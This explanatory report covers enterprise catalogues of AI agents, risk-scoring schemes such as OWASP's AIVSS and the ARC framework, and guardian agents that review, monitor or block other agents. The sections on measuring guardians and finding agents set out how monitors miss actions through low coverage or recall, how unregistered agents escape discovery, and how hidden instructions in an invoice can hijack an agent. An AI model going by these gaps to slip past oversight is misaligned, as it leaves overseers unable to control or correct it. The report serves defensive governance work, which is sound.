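# Risk-scored catalogues of AI agents and guardian agents: how they work and how reliably they catch problems

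## What agent catalogues and guardian agents are

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and takes actions through tools, such as a payment system, a mailbox or a code repository, with limited human involvement. Some companies now run large numbers of agents. Analysts and security vendors generally advise these companies to list their agents in a catalogue, give each one a risk score, and use other AI systems, called guardian agents, to watch them and stop harmful actions. Most of this advice dates from 2025 and 2026, and much of its vocabulary comes from one research and advisory firm, Gartner.

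A company might have 300 agents that match invoices to purchase orders and queue payments, answer customers and issue small refunds, or fix bugs and run tests. If each agent makes 200 tool calls (single requests to other software, such as looking up an account or sending a message) on a working day, they take 60,000 actions a day. The agent and call counts are invented but plausible. An employee who spent thirty seconds on each action could review 960 in eight hours, so reviewing them all would take about 63 full-time employees. Thirty seconds is often too little, because whether a refund is right may depend on something the customer wrote six steps earlier. The reviewer then needs the trace, the step-by-step record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results.

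Most of that reading would reveal no problems. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, covers 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through the company's models. Anthropic used its model Claude to score the calls from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (substantial harm). The vast majority scored low, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, the 300 agents would still take about 480 irreversible actions a day, though most would presumably be harmless, since even an email to a customer counts as irreversible. The data come from one provider, nearly half the calls were for software engineering, and Anthropic's staff could not check Claude's labels against the raw data by hand because of privacy constraints.

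People also check less as the work gets harder. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Among users of Claude Code, its coding agent, newcomers let the agent run without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often (in about 9% of turns, against 5% for newcomers), so some of them seem to have replaced step-by-step approval with looser monitoring. That works for a programmer watching one agent, but it's hard to see how it would work for 300.

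Few companies had 300 agents in 2025. When Gartner (2025) polled 147 chief information officers and heads of IT at a webinar that May, 24% had deployed fewer than a dozen and 4% more than a dozen. By contrast, VentureBeat reports that Microsoft can see more than 500,000 agents in its own corporate environment. Gartner (2026) forecast in April that the average Fortune 500 company would have over 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. The announcement gives no method for forecasting this ten-thousandfold rise.

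### Catalogues and risk scores

An agent catalogue is an organisation's list of its agents, with each agent's owner, purpose, permissions and status. Some vendors call it an inventory or registry. An agent that is in use but not on the list is called an unregistered or shadow agent. The catalogue is the second of Gartner's six steps against "agent sprawl", after the rules on who may build agents, because a company must know that an agent exists before it can fit controls to its risk.

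Which systems belong in a catalogue depends on the definition of an agent, and Anthropic notes that there is no agreed definition. Its own study counted any AI system with tools that let it act. Gartner (2024) used a narrower definition, describing agentic systems as ones that "autonomously plan and take actions to meet user-defined goals". A support chatbot that can look up an order is an agent by Anthropic's definition but arguably not by Gartner's. Two companies with identical software could therefore report very different numbers of agents, even if each catalogue was complete by that company's definition.

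A risk score is a number or band that ranks an agent, or a flaw in it, by the harm it could do or by the signs that it is misbehaving. An agent can rank high on one measure and low on the other. An agent with authority to pay suppliers could do a lot of harm even if it never makes a mistake. An agent that summarises documents could do little harm, but if it starts opening payroll files, it may be misbehaving. If a single score combines the two measures, the security team can't tell from it whether to cut the agent's permissions or investigate its behaviour.

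The simplest scores are bands. In May 2026 Gartner (2026) argued that companies go wrong by treating agents as "either locked down or fully trusted", and forecast that by 2027 40% of enterprises would demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps that they found only after something had gone wrong in production. Its remedy is a scale of four autonomy levels, which IT-Online's *Uniform governance across AI agents will lead to their failure* (2026) sets out in full:

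- Level 1, observe: the agent only reads defined data sources and shows its output to the user who asked. Gartner recommends light controls, such as limited data access and usage logs.
- Level 2, advise: the agent drafts or recommends, and a human reviews the output and carries out the action. Here the company should also test accuracy and train its staff not to lean on the advice too heavily.
- Level 3, act with approval: the agent can write data, send messages or change configurations once a human has approved each action. Gartner warns that approvals degrade under time pressure and fatigue.
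- Level 4, act autonomously: the agent works within set limits, and humans look at exceptions, logs and totals. The company needs continuous monitoring, a quick way to undo actions, and circuit breakers that halt the agent when it crosses a threshold.

The case for grading agents is that no uniform set of controls suits them all. Strict controls slow down harmless agents and drive employees to build their own out of sight, while loose ones leave autonomous agents under-supervised. That seems right, but autonomy is a poor measure of danger. In Anthropic's data, for example, calls that automatically sent meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. A company that scored its agents by autonomy alone would watch the reminders more closely than the medical records. Gartner similarly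 tells companies to treat an agent's ability to act separately from the scope of its access.

### Guardian agents

A guardian agent is an AI-based system that reviews, monitors or blocks the actions of other agents, called monitored agents. It may use fixed rules, a model judge, or both. Fixed rules are checks written in advance, such as "no payment above 5,000 euros", that always give the same verdict on the same action. A model judge is a language model that decides whether an action or a trace is acceptable.

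IT Brew credits Gartner with coining the term. It appears in the firm's predictions of October 2024, where Gartner (2024) expected 40% of chief information officers to demand guardian agents by 2028. A fuller definition followed in June 2025, when Gartner described technologies that work partly as assistants, helping people to review and monitor AI, and partly as agents in their own right that can redirect or block what another agent does. It named three roles:

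- Reviewers check AI-generated content for accuracy and acceptable use.
- Monitors track agents' actions so that a human or another AI can follow up.
- Protectors adjust or block actions and permissions automatically while the agent is running.

In the company with 300 agents, a reviewer would read a support agent's draft reply and notice that it promises a refund the company doesn't offer. A monitor would raise an alert when an invoice agent opens payroll records, and a protector would hold back the payment.

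These roles overlap. In Computer Weekly's *Guardian agents*, Gartner analyst Daryl Plummer describes a guardian that checks machine translations before they reach the reader. He calls it a protector, though under the June definition checking content is the reviewer's job. Gartner's *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI* presents roughly the same three roles as stages the technology will pass through, from quality control to observation to protection. The difference between a monitor and a protector matters because the money may still be gone even when a monitor correctly flags a bad payment.

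In February 2026 Plummer and his colleague Avivah Litan published Gartner's first *Market Guide for Guardian Agents*. Gartner uses market guides for young markets in which it doesn't yet rank vendors. An article in The Hacker News by Orchid Security, an identity-security vendor, quotes from the guide. The guide requires capabilities in three areas. *Visibility and traceability* means the company can see its agents and follow what each one did. *Continuous assurance and evaluation* means repeated checks that the agents remain secure and compliant. *Runtime inspection and enforcement* means comparing agents' actions with goals and policies in real time, and stepping in when the actions diverge from them.

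*Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)*, a set of reading notes on a security wiki, places the agent catalogue inside the visibility requirement, so Gartner's scheme treats the catalogue and the guardian as one package. A companion page, *AI Agent Catalog*, adds that the catalogue must score each agent's risk and track it over time, and that agents with high scores should be supervised more closely. According to the notes, a product needs all three capabilities to count as a guardian agent. A system that only raises alerts would therefore no longer qualify, although it counted as a "monitor" in June 2025. *Guardian Agent*, on the same wiki, also excludes pure rule engines, even if they do the same work. The plainer definition above is more useful for weighing evidence because it counts a model that only reads traces as a guardian.

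A guardian agent is itself an AI system, so it could be unreliable for the same reasons as the agents it supervises. DTEX's *Gartner® Market Guide for Guardian Agents* (2026), a vendor's page, quotes Gartner's view that agents "simply can't be trusted to follow instructions as intended". Gartner accepts that this applies to guardians too, and tells companies to monitor them in real time and keep logs that nobody can alter. It leaves open how reliable the whole arrangement is when one fallible system supervises another.

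### How far to trust Gartner's numbers

Gartner sells research to companies that buy technology and to companies that make it. Advising the makers, Lee (2026) urged technology chief executives in *AI Vendor Race* to build AI guardrails because they shorten the sales cycle. Gartner's guide to guardian agents circulates largely as marketing. AgilePoint, a vendor named in the guide, gives copies away on its page *Market Guide for Guardian Agents*. Holistic AI, also named in it, quotes the advice that organisations need guardians independent of any one platform and adds that it "couldn't agree more". Gartner states, in a notice that Cato Networks reproduces, that it endorses no vendor. Gartner could still be right about what companies need, but everyone who passes its message along has something to sell.

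Gartner's forecasts of guardian agents' market share have already changed. In June 2025 it expected them to take 10 to 15% of the agentic AI market by 2030. The wiki's notes on the February 2026 guide give "at least 6%", or more than $3 billion a year. IT Brew reports that Gartner puts current spending on guardians below 1% of companies' agentic AI budgets and expects 5 to 7% by 2028. The guide described deployments in early 2026 as "mainly prototypes or pilots", with some advanced organisations already using early versions, so there was little everyday experience to measure.

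### Measuring what a guardian catches

Suppose a guardian examines 100 actions, of which 10 are harmful. (That is a far higher share than a working company would put up with, but it keeps the numbers whole.)

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

*Recall* is the share of harmful actions that the guardian flags (8 of 10, or 80%). The other two are misses. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions that it flags (9 of 90, or 10%). *Precision* is the share of flagged actions that are harmful (8 of 17, or about 47%), so more than half of the alerts are false. The *base rate* is the share of all actions that are harmful, here 10%. Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Recall and the false alarm rate are each calculated within one kind of action, so they can stay the same while precision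 falls sharply because harmful actions have become rarer.

*Coverage* is the share of agents, or of their actions, that the guardian sees, and it can't be calculated from the table. If the company's agents took 200 actions in the same period and only 100 passed through the guardian, coverage was 50%. If harm was just as common among the other 100, there were 20 harmful actions in total and the guardian flagged 8 of them, or 40%. The vendor could still truthfully advertise 80% recall, because that figure counts only the actions the guardian saw.

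All of these figures depend on someone's decision about which actions count as harmful. Gartner expects that through 2028 at least 80% of unauthorised agent transactions will come from breaches of a company's own policies, such as oversharing information, and the rest from malicious attacks. If so, much of what a guardian agent has to catch will look like an ordinary task done with data the agent shouldn't have used, and two reviewers may well label the same action differently.

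### The two claims

The advice rests on two claims that evidence could support or undermine. The first is that risk scores direct attention well. If so, different assessors should give the same agent about the same score, and agents with high scores should go on to cause more of the harm. The second is that guardians catch problems, or "ward off adverse outcomes", in the words of the guide that DTEX quotes. That requires high recall, wide coverage, a false alarm rate that staff can manage, and intervention early enough to matter. The claims are separate, since a company could rank its agents perfectly and still give the riskiest ones a guardian that misses most of what they do.

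There are several kinds of evidence. Surveys record what companies believe about their own agents. Scoring studies compare different assessors' scores with one another and with later harm. Probability theory shows how well any detector can perform when harm is rare. Tests on traces that people have already labelled measure recall, and live experiments run a guardian alongside a working agent. Figures from everyday use are more realistic than tests, but often nobody knows how many harmful actions the guardian missed. Incident reports can show who or what noticed a problem, but they cover only incidents that somebody noticed.

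## What a catalogue records and how many agents it misses

Unregistered agents tend to have neither a risk score nor a guardian. A registered agent's risk score can also be based on bad data, for example if its record lists the wrong permissions or an owner who left last year.

### What a useful record contains

There is no agreed list of fields, but the proposals overlap. *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), by the Cloud Security Alliance, a cloud security non-profit, recommends recording who owns an agent, where it runs, what it may access and how it proves its identity to other systems. Below is a fuller record, with invented details, for one of the invoice agents in the earlier example.

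| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of accounts payable, by name |
| Purpose | Match supplier invoices to purchase orders and queue payments |
| Model | A commercial model on a cloud platform, with its exact release |
| Tools | Read the invoice mailbox, look up purchase orders, queue a payment |
| Data reached | Invoices, purchase orders, suppliers' bank details, the shared finance drive (including payroll) |
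| Credentials | Its own service account, with a key that changes every 90 days |
| Autonomy | Level 3 on Gartner's scale: a person approves each payment |
| Status | In use since March 2026, next review in December |
| Version | 14, after a change to its instructions on 2 September |

The tools and the data need separate rows because a reviewer who looked only at the tools would miss other data the agent's account can open. None of the three tools needs the finance drive, but the service account can open it. If someone later gives the agent a tool for reading files, or steals its key, the payroll is exposed.

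The version matters because an agent can change a lot while keeping the same name. New instructions or one more tool can make a harmless agent risky, so a score calculated for version 13 may be wrong for version 14.

### How agents get into the catalogue

The simplest way to fill a catalogue is for the people who build agents to register them. Builders know an agent's purpose and owner, which are hard to work out from a log. But some builders don't register their agents, and others don't realise that they have built one. An accountant who ticks a box marked "resolve queries automatically", for example, probably doesn't think of it as deploying an agent. *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), by the Cloud Security Alliance, describes agents that arrive as a plugin, a feature that someone switches on in bought software, or a quick internal script that gains access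 to several systems.

A company can also import records from the cloud platforms where its agents run. A platform should have a nearly complete list of the agents it hosts, often including each agent's model and settings. The import leaves out agents that run elsewhere, and there can be many of them. In one Cloud Security Alliance survey, 66% of respondents had agents in public clouds, but 37% had them on their own premises and 36% in private clouds.

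Other methods look for agents that nobody has reported. Sign-in logs show which accounts opened which systems, so an agent with its own account is fairly easy to find, but one that signs in as an employee looks like that employee. This seems to be common. In the same survey, 43% of organisations used or planned to use usernames and passwords for their agents, and 44% static API keys (long-lived codes that a program presents in place of a password). The main result of a smaller survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, which drew 228 responses in January 2026, is its title, *More Than Two Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions*. Aembit, which sells access controls for agents, sponsored that survey.

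Network traffic has a similar weakness. A connection to an AI provider shows that some program is using a model, but a chat window and an agent can produce much the same traffic. It would help if agents identified themselves, but only seven of the 30 widely used agent products documented in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) publish stable labels and network addresses by which others can recognise them. Six of the 30 use labels like those of the Chrome browser, so their traffic resembles a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from. These labels mainly serve the websites that agents visit, but a company's own network monitors could use them too. The monitors would still miss an agent that runs inside a supplier's software if its traffic never crosses the company's network.

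Device scans search staff computers for known agent programs. They can find coding agents and personal assistants that no cloud platform hosts, but they miss programs the scanner doesn't recognise and computers the company doesn't manage.

All these searches turn up an account, a connection or a program. Somebody still has to find out who owns it and what it is for before the catalogue has a useful record of it.

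### Microsoft Agent 365

Agent 365, Microsoft's product for listing and controlling agents, was on general sale by early May 2026 and combines most of these methods. Its registry covers agents that customers build with Microsoft's tools and agents from partner companies such as Zendesk and n8n. Before May, administrators could look up agents in two Microsoft consoles. Microsoft's *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365* announced the removal of the registry pages from one of them and called Agent 365 the "single source of truth" for finding and managing agents.

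Microsoft's registry sync feature lets a customer connect its Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud account to Agent 365, which then imports the agents it finds there. Microsoft introduced the feature as a public preview in *Choose an ecosystem partner for agent security and governance* and promised that administrators would soon be able to start, stop and delete those agents from Agent 365. In its product roadmap, Microsoft (2026) planned the full release for July.

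A cloud import won't find agents on employees' own machines because, as Microsoft points out, they can read files, run code and act for the user without touching any managed cloud service. Agent 365 instead uses two Microsoft security products, Defender and Intune, to look for them on Windows devices. At first it looked only for OpenClaw, an autonomous assistant that runs on the user's computer. Customers in an early-access programme could see which devices were running OpenClaw and block the common ways of running it.

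From June 2026 Microsoft planned to add more context for each local agent:

- the device it runs on
- the MCP servers set up for it (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting models to tools and data)
- the identities associated with it
- the cloud resources that those identities can reach.

That would automatically fill in much of the tools, credentials and data rows of the record above. The identities may also suggest who the owner is, but a person would still have to enter the purpose.

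Microsoft's coverage of local agents has since grown. Cloud Wars, a trade publication, reports that Defender's on-device protections now support Claude Code, GitHub Copilot's command-line tool and apps, OpenAI's Codex command-line tool, and OpenClaw. Microsoft is also extending Defender to analyse how exposed each local agent is, so security teams can deal with the riskiest first.

This still seems to cover agents by named product. A small agent that an employee wrote would presumably not show up until it signed in somewhere or sent traffic that another control inspects. Agent 365 has such a control, which can inspect the internet traffic of agents on staff devices and help identify AI services that the company hasn't approved. But Microsoft's announcement describes device discovery only for Windows, and it doesn't give the share of a customer's agents that the whole system finds. Microsoft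 can see 500,000 agents in its own corporate environment, but that count doesn't show the share found either, because it leaves out any agents Microsoft can't see.

### What the surveys show

The main evidence on how complete catalogues are comes from three surveys that the Cloud Security Alliance published in 2026. A company that sells security products for agents paid for each survey and helped write its questions, and the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. The respondents were IT and security professionals from organisations of various sizes and locations.

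| Sponsor | When | Responses | Result on completeness | Had an agent incident in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strata Identity | September and October 2025 | 285 | 21% keep a real-time list of agents | no figure |
| Zenity | September and November 2025 | 445 | 54% report 1 to 100 unsanctioned agents | 47% |
| Token Security | January 2026 | 418 | 82% found a previously unknown agent in the past year | 65% |

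The 82% comes from the survey for Token Security. In its press release, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents in their environments". By the Alliance's own paraphrase, though, respondents seem to have been asked whether, in the past year, they had discovered at least one agent or workflow that security or IT didn't previously know about. *Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (Simko, 2026), a post on Token's blog, describes agents or workflows created entirely without the knowledge of the security, IT or governance teams. An agent that IT approved and then forgot would fit the Alliance's description but not Simko's. Both descriptions cover workflows as well as agents, so they could include a good deal of ordinary automation.

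Either way, the figure depends partly on how hard companies look. A company that found one unregistered script and registered it is counted in the 82%, even if its catalogue is now complete, while a company that has never searched is counted in the other 18%. The 41% who made such discoveries several times may have registered fewer of their agents than other companies did, or they may have searched more thoroughly.

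The Alliance sees a mismatch between the 82% and the 68% who expressed high confidence in their visibility. If both percentages cover the whole sample, at least half of the respondents gave both answers. But a company that has 300 agents on its list and finds two more could reasonably be confident, because it had already listed over 99% of the agents it now knows about. The Alliance also offers a milder reading, which seems more accurate: companies may see enough to run their agents from day to day, but not enough to be sure that their controls reach all of them. Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps* reports a lower figure from a survey with stricter wording, in which only 23% of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders claimed *full* visibility. The vendor Rubrik ran that survey, and in its report it calls even 23% a likely overestimate.

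*More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Zenity, comes closest to counting the missing agents. It reports that 54% of organisations had between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. That range is too wide to be much use, since one unsanctioned agent among a thousand is a very different problem from a hundred among 150. Some unsanctioned agents may also be in the catalogue, if the security team has found them but not yet decided what to do with them. Even agents that companies know about often seem to lack a defined owner. Only 15% of respondents said that more than three quarters of their agents had one.

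In the survey for Strata, 21% of respondents had a real-time list of their agents, 32% had one that they updated less promptly, 32% planned to build one within a year, 8% had none and 9% weren't sure. Roughly half therefore had a list of some kind. Asked where they kept it, 60% named a custom or standalone database, 42% the system that manages employee sign-ins, 34% an internal register of services and 17% an outside agent platform. Because these add up to 153%, many organisations must keep more than one list, and an agent may be on one but not another. A real-time list may also be incomplete, since one that covers only a single cloud platform would presumably qualify. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) also concedes in its press release that respondents' estimates of how many agents they have show confusion over what an autonomous agent is.

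Catalogues can also wrongly show that an agent has been fully retired. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), the report for Token, 59% of organisations clearly document what their agents are for and 68% review permissions, but only 21% have a formal process for retiring agents and only 19% are highly confident that they retire them fully. If the invoice agent's project ended and someone marked it "retired" without closing its service account, that account could still access the finance drive.

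Two surveys by the same organisation, a few months apart, found that 47% and 65% of companies had an agent incident in the past year. With samples of this size, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce an 18-point gap. Incidents may have become more common over the winter, but the questions may also have differed, since the Token survey apparently included incidents with autonomous workflows. None of the organisations with an incident in the Token survey reported zero business impact, perhaps because respondents only counted something as an incident if it did damage. Neither figure shows whether the agents involved were in a catalogue, so the surveys can't establish that unregistered agents cause more incidents than registered ones.

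These survey results rest on what one person at each organisation remembered or guessed. The Cloud Security Alliance invited people to answer about 29 questions in five minutes, with gift cards and a pair of headphones as prizes. The invitation, *The Age of Autonomous Action*, appears to be for the Token survey. Five minutes allows about ten seconds per question, too little time to look anything up. People with a shadow-agent problem may also have been keener to take part. Each sponsor sells a remedy for the problem its survey found, which is a reason to check the wording of the headlines, though it doesn't make the answers false.

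A company could estimate how many agents its catalogue misses by searching for agents in a second way and comparing the results. Suppose builders have registered 200 agents, and a separate search finds 60, of which 40 are already in the catalogue. The catalogue then holds about two thirds of the agents, and the true total is around 300. This works only if the search is as likely to find an unregistered agent as a registered one. If unregistered agents are harder to find, as they may be, the true total is higher. Even a rough estimate of this kind would be more informative than survey answers about confidence, but none of these surveys reports one.

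### What developers leave undisclosed

When a company buys an agent, part of the record depends on what the developer discloses. For the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues tried to fill in 45 fields for each of 30 products, using public documents and correspondence with the developers. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. The gaps were worst on safety, where 135 of 240 fields were empty. Platforms for building workflow agents lacked 66% of their safety information, compared with 44% for chat products. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields.

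Several of these gaps directly affect oversight. For 25 of the 30 products, the developer has published no internal safety results, and for 23 there is no information on outside testing. Twelve either offer no usage monitoring or only tell users when they reach their limit. Four that act autonomously have no documented way for the user to stop them. An empty field means only that Staufer and colleagues found no public information, so some developers may do better than they appear to. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

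Even the model can be hard to record. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, selects one of OpenAI's models automatically, so the customer may not know which model handled a given task. The customer can still record "an OpenAI model, chosen by HubSpot", but can't easily tell when a change of model has made the risk score out of date.

The Index can't substitute for a company's catalogue, because it describes products and leaves out agents that companies build for internal use. Two companies might also use the same product differently, one to read a holiday calendar and the other to change payroll records. Staufer and colleagues observe that the maker of an agent platform can't anticipate every use, and the customer can't inspect how the underlying model behaves. What the maker and the customer know has to be combined, and the company's catalogue is a sensible place to do it.

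### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance on agents is recent and mostly voluntary. Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), calls it the first of its kind. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assess and limit the risks in advance, make humans meaningfully accountable, add technical controls, and enable users to take responsibility. None of these headings mentions a catalogue, though the first two would be hard to follow without one.

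Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI covers every organisation that deploys agents in the country, whether it builds or buys them. A catalogue that supported the framework would therefore need to include the agents inside bought software, which it is likely to miss if it relies on builders to register their agents. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

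The United States is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outline a possible project for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. The draft consists mostly of questions and doesn't require anyone to keep an inventory. Several questions concern what a catalogue should record: what information is essential to an agent's identity, whether that information should stay fixed or change with the task, and how to tie an agent's actions to the person who authorised them. Booth, Fisher and colleagues also suggest building on existing standards, including one for automatically creating, updating and revoking accounts across systems, which could help with the retired invoice agent whose key still works.

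The NIST project would start with agents inside companies, where there is more control over the agents and the systems they reach, and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the outline of a talk on NIST's next steps that Galluzzo is due to give on 10 November 2026.

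## How an agent's risk score is calculated

A risk score can measure the severity of a known flaw, such as a mail reader that lets outsiders slip instructions to the agent. It can also measure the harm that the agent's design would allow it to do, or the signs that it is misbehaving now.

The invoice agent from the earlier example might have a moderate flaw that nobody has exploited, high potential for harm because its account can open the payroll, and normal behaviour today. The three ratings go out of date at different speeds, because potential harm changes when someone edits the agent, while behaviour can change within minutes.

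### The severity of a flaw

Security teams usually rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An assessor records how an attacker could reach the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what access it requires, whether a user has to do anything, and how much damage would follow. CVSS 4.0 rates damage to the flawed system separately from damage to other systems. The separate ratings are useful for agents because an attacker who takes over an agent may gain access to everything its tools can reach.

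OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, argues that the same flaw is more dangerous in an agent than in ordinary software. For example, an attacker can steal data by exploiting a database flaw in a passive reporting tool, but the same flaw in an autonomous agent could lead the agent to read the database, work out what is valuable and email it to a competitor. OWASP's scoring system for agents, AIVSS, therefore starts from the CVSS score and increases it to reflect what the agent can do.

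AIVSS version 0.8 bases the uplift on ten factors, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. The last column below shows the scores for a more autonomous version of the invoice agent, which pays routine invoices without approval, remembers suppliers between sessions, passes disputes to a second agent and can edit its own instructions.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human approves every action | Acts alone only in test or non-critical settings | Acts alone in live or critical systems | 1 |
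| Tools | None, or read-only | Reads and writes within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools, such as control of a cloud account | 0.5 |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Plain language for looking things up | Plain-language prompts drive planning and tool use | 1 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as a user's location | Broad signals drive its decisions | 0.5 |
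| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Varies within strict guardrails | Varies widely, with weak guardrails | 1 |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | No memory | Remembers within a session | Remembers across sessions | 1 |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching | Takes on different roles as it runs | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex coordination among agents | 0.5 |
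| Self-modification | None | Can change its own prompt or settings | Can change its tools, or write and run code | 0.5 |

The factors add up to 6.5. The assessor then calculates the uplift, which OWASP calls the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS), and the final score:

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or a detailed description of one exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP's default is 0.97 because many attacks on agents are written in plain language, so turning a demonstration into a real attack takes little work. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no protection, 0.83 for partial protection, and 0.67 for strong protection that the company has tested and can enforce consistently.

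Suppose an outsider can hide instructions in an invoice attachment, the flaw has a CVSS score of 6.0, and somebody has published a working exploit. The gap between 6.0 and the maximum is 4.0, so the uplift is 4.0 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 2.5. The flaw scores 8.5 without mitigation, 7.1 with partial mitigation and 5.7 with strong mitigation. AIVSS uses the same bands as CVSS: Low up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0. The flaw is therefore Medium if the assessor rates the company's mitigation as strong, and High otherwise.

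The mitigation rating has a large effect on the score. In this example, moving a single factor by half a point changes the unmitigated score by only 0.2, while rating the defences "partial" instead of "weak" lowers it by 1.4. The rating also caps the score at 8.3 for partial mitigation, so no flaw can be Critical, and at 6.7 for strong mitigation, so no flaw can be High or Critical. OWASP tells assessors to assume weak mitigation unless they can show otherwise. It describes the 0.67 multiplier for strong mitigation as a provisional value that its contributors agreed on but have not yet calibrated against experience.

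An earlier draft of AIVSS gives quite a different answer. In version 0.5, OWASP simply averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum, then applied the threat multiplier:

AIVSS = ((CVSS + factor sum) ÷ 2) × threat multiplier

For the invoice agent's flaw, that comes to ((6.0 + 6.5) ÷ 2) × 0.97, or 6.1. The flaw is Medium under version 0.5 and High under version 0.8, before any mitigation. (The two lists of factors differ slightly, since version 0.5 scores goal-driven planning where version 0.8 scores natural language. The comparison assumes that the sum stays at 6.5.)

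OWASP had good reason to drop the average, which let an agent's modest abilities lower the score of a severe flaw. In one of OWASP's worked examples, a compromised software library lets an attacker take over the agent's host machine. The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.3, but version 0.5 gave the agent a factor sum of only 1.0 and an overall score of 5.0, or Medium. Version 0.8 gives 9.7. OWASP also raised the factor sum to 6.5 between the two versions, but that made little difference, because the new formula would have given 9.4 even with the old sum.

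However, the new formula makes it harder to rank the most serious risks. OWASP scored largely the same ten scenarios under both versions. Version 0.5 rated none Critical, four High, five Medium and one Low. Version 0.8, with no mitigation, rates seven Critical and three High. OWASP advises users to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so a security team with those ten findings would have seven tied for first priority.

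OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores, because they are ordinal: a score of 8 is worse than a score of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. The same objection applies to the formula, which adds up ten ordinal ratings as though their steps were equal. Moving from session memory to long-term memory adds half a point, and so does moving from test systems to live payments. These two changes probably don't matter equally to a company whose agent pays suppliers.

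AIVSS also can't score an agent that has no known flaw, however much damage the agent could do, so a company can't use it to rank its whole catalogue. OWASP suggests that a committee combine the scores with its own judgement to class each agent as High, Moderate or Low risk, and that the class determine how much review the agent gets before release.

### The harm an agent could do by design

Other methods rate the agent itself, using much the same information as a good catalogue record. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. The last column below gives the ratings for the original invoice agent, in the version where a person approves each payment, assuming the agent has no memory.

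| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human approves every action | Acts alone, but a human can step in | No real-time oversight | 1 |
| Decision scope | Its own task | A whole function | The whole company | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Chained steps | Continuous feedback loops | 2 |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Creates or changes content | Carries out transactions | 2 |
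| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Outside systems | 2 |
| Blast radius | One user | A team or department | The company or the public | 2 |
| Persistence | No memory | Within a session | Long-term | 1 |
| Reversibility | Full | Partial | None, or effects that cascade | 2 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Directs fleets of agents | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Public | Internal or confidential | Regulated or highly valuable | 3 |
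| Aggregation risk | None | Limited | Builds up across sessions or by inference | 1 |
| Data egress | Constrained outputs | Several controlled outputs | Several tools or outside channels | 1 |

The total is 19 and the average 1.58. ARC also asks for an autonomy level from 1 to 5, based on the user's role, which runs from directing every action to merely observing. It then assigns a tier:

- Tier 1 (low risk): every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.
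- Tier 2 (medium risk): the highest dimension scores 2, or the average is at least 1.5.
- Tier 3 (high risk): any dimension scores 3, or the autonomy level is 5.

The invoice agent is in Tier 3 only because its service account can open the payroll on the finance drive. If the company blocked that access, the agent's data sensitivity score would arguably fall to 2 and the agent would move to Tier 2, so the scoring helps identify a simple fix. Tier 3 agents get the most demanding controls, such as outside validation, continuous monitoring and perhaps board approval. Tier 1 agents need little more than documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs.

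An agent's tier depends only on its highest dimension score and its autonomy level. Liu and colleagues say the average score separates low from medium risk, but it never changes the tier. If every dimension scores 1, the average is always 1. If any dimension scores 2 or 3, that score already puts the agent in Tier 2 or Tier 3.

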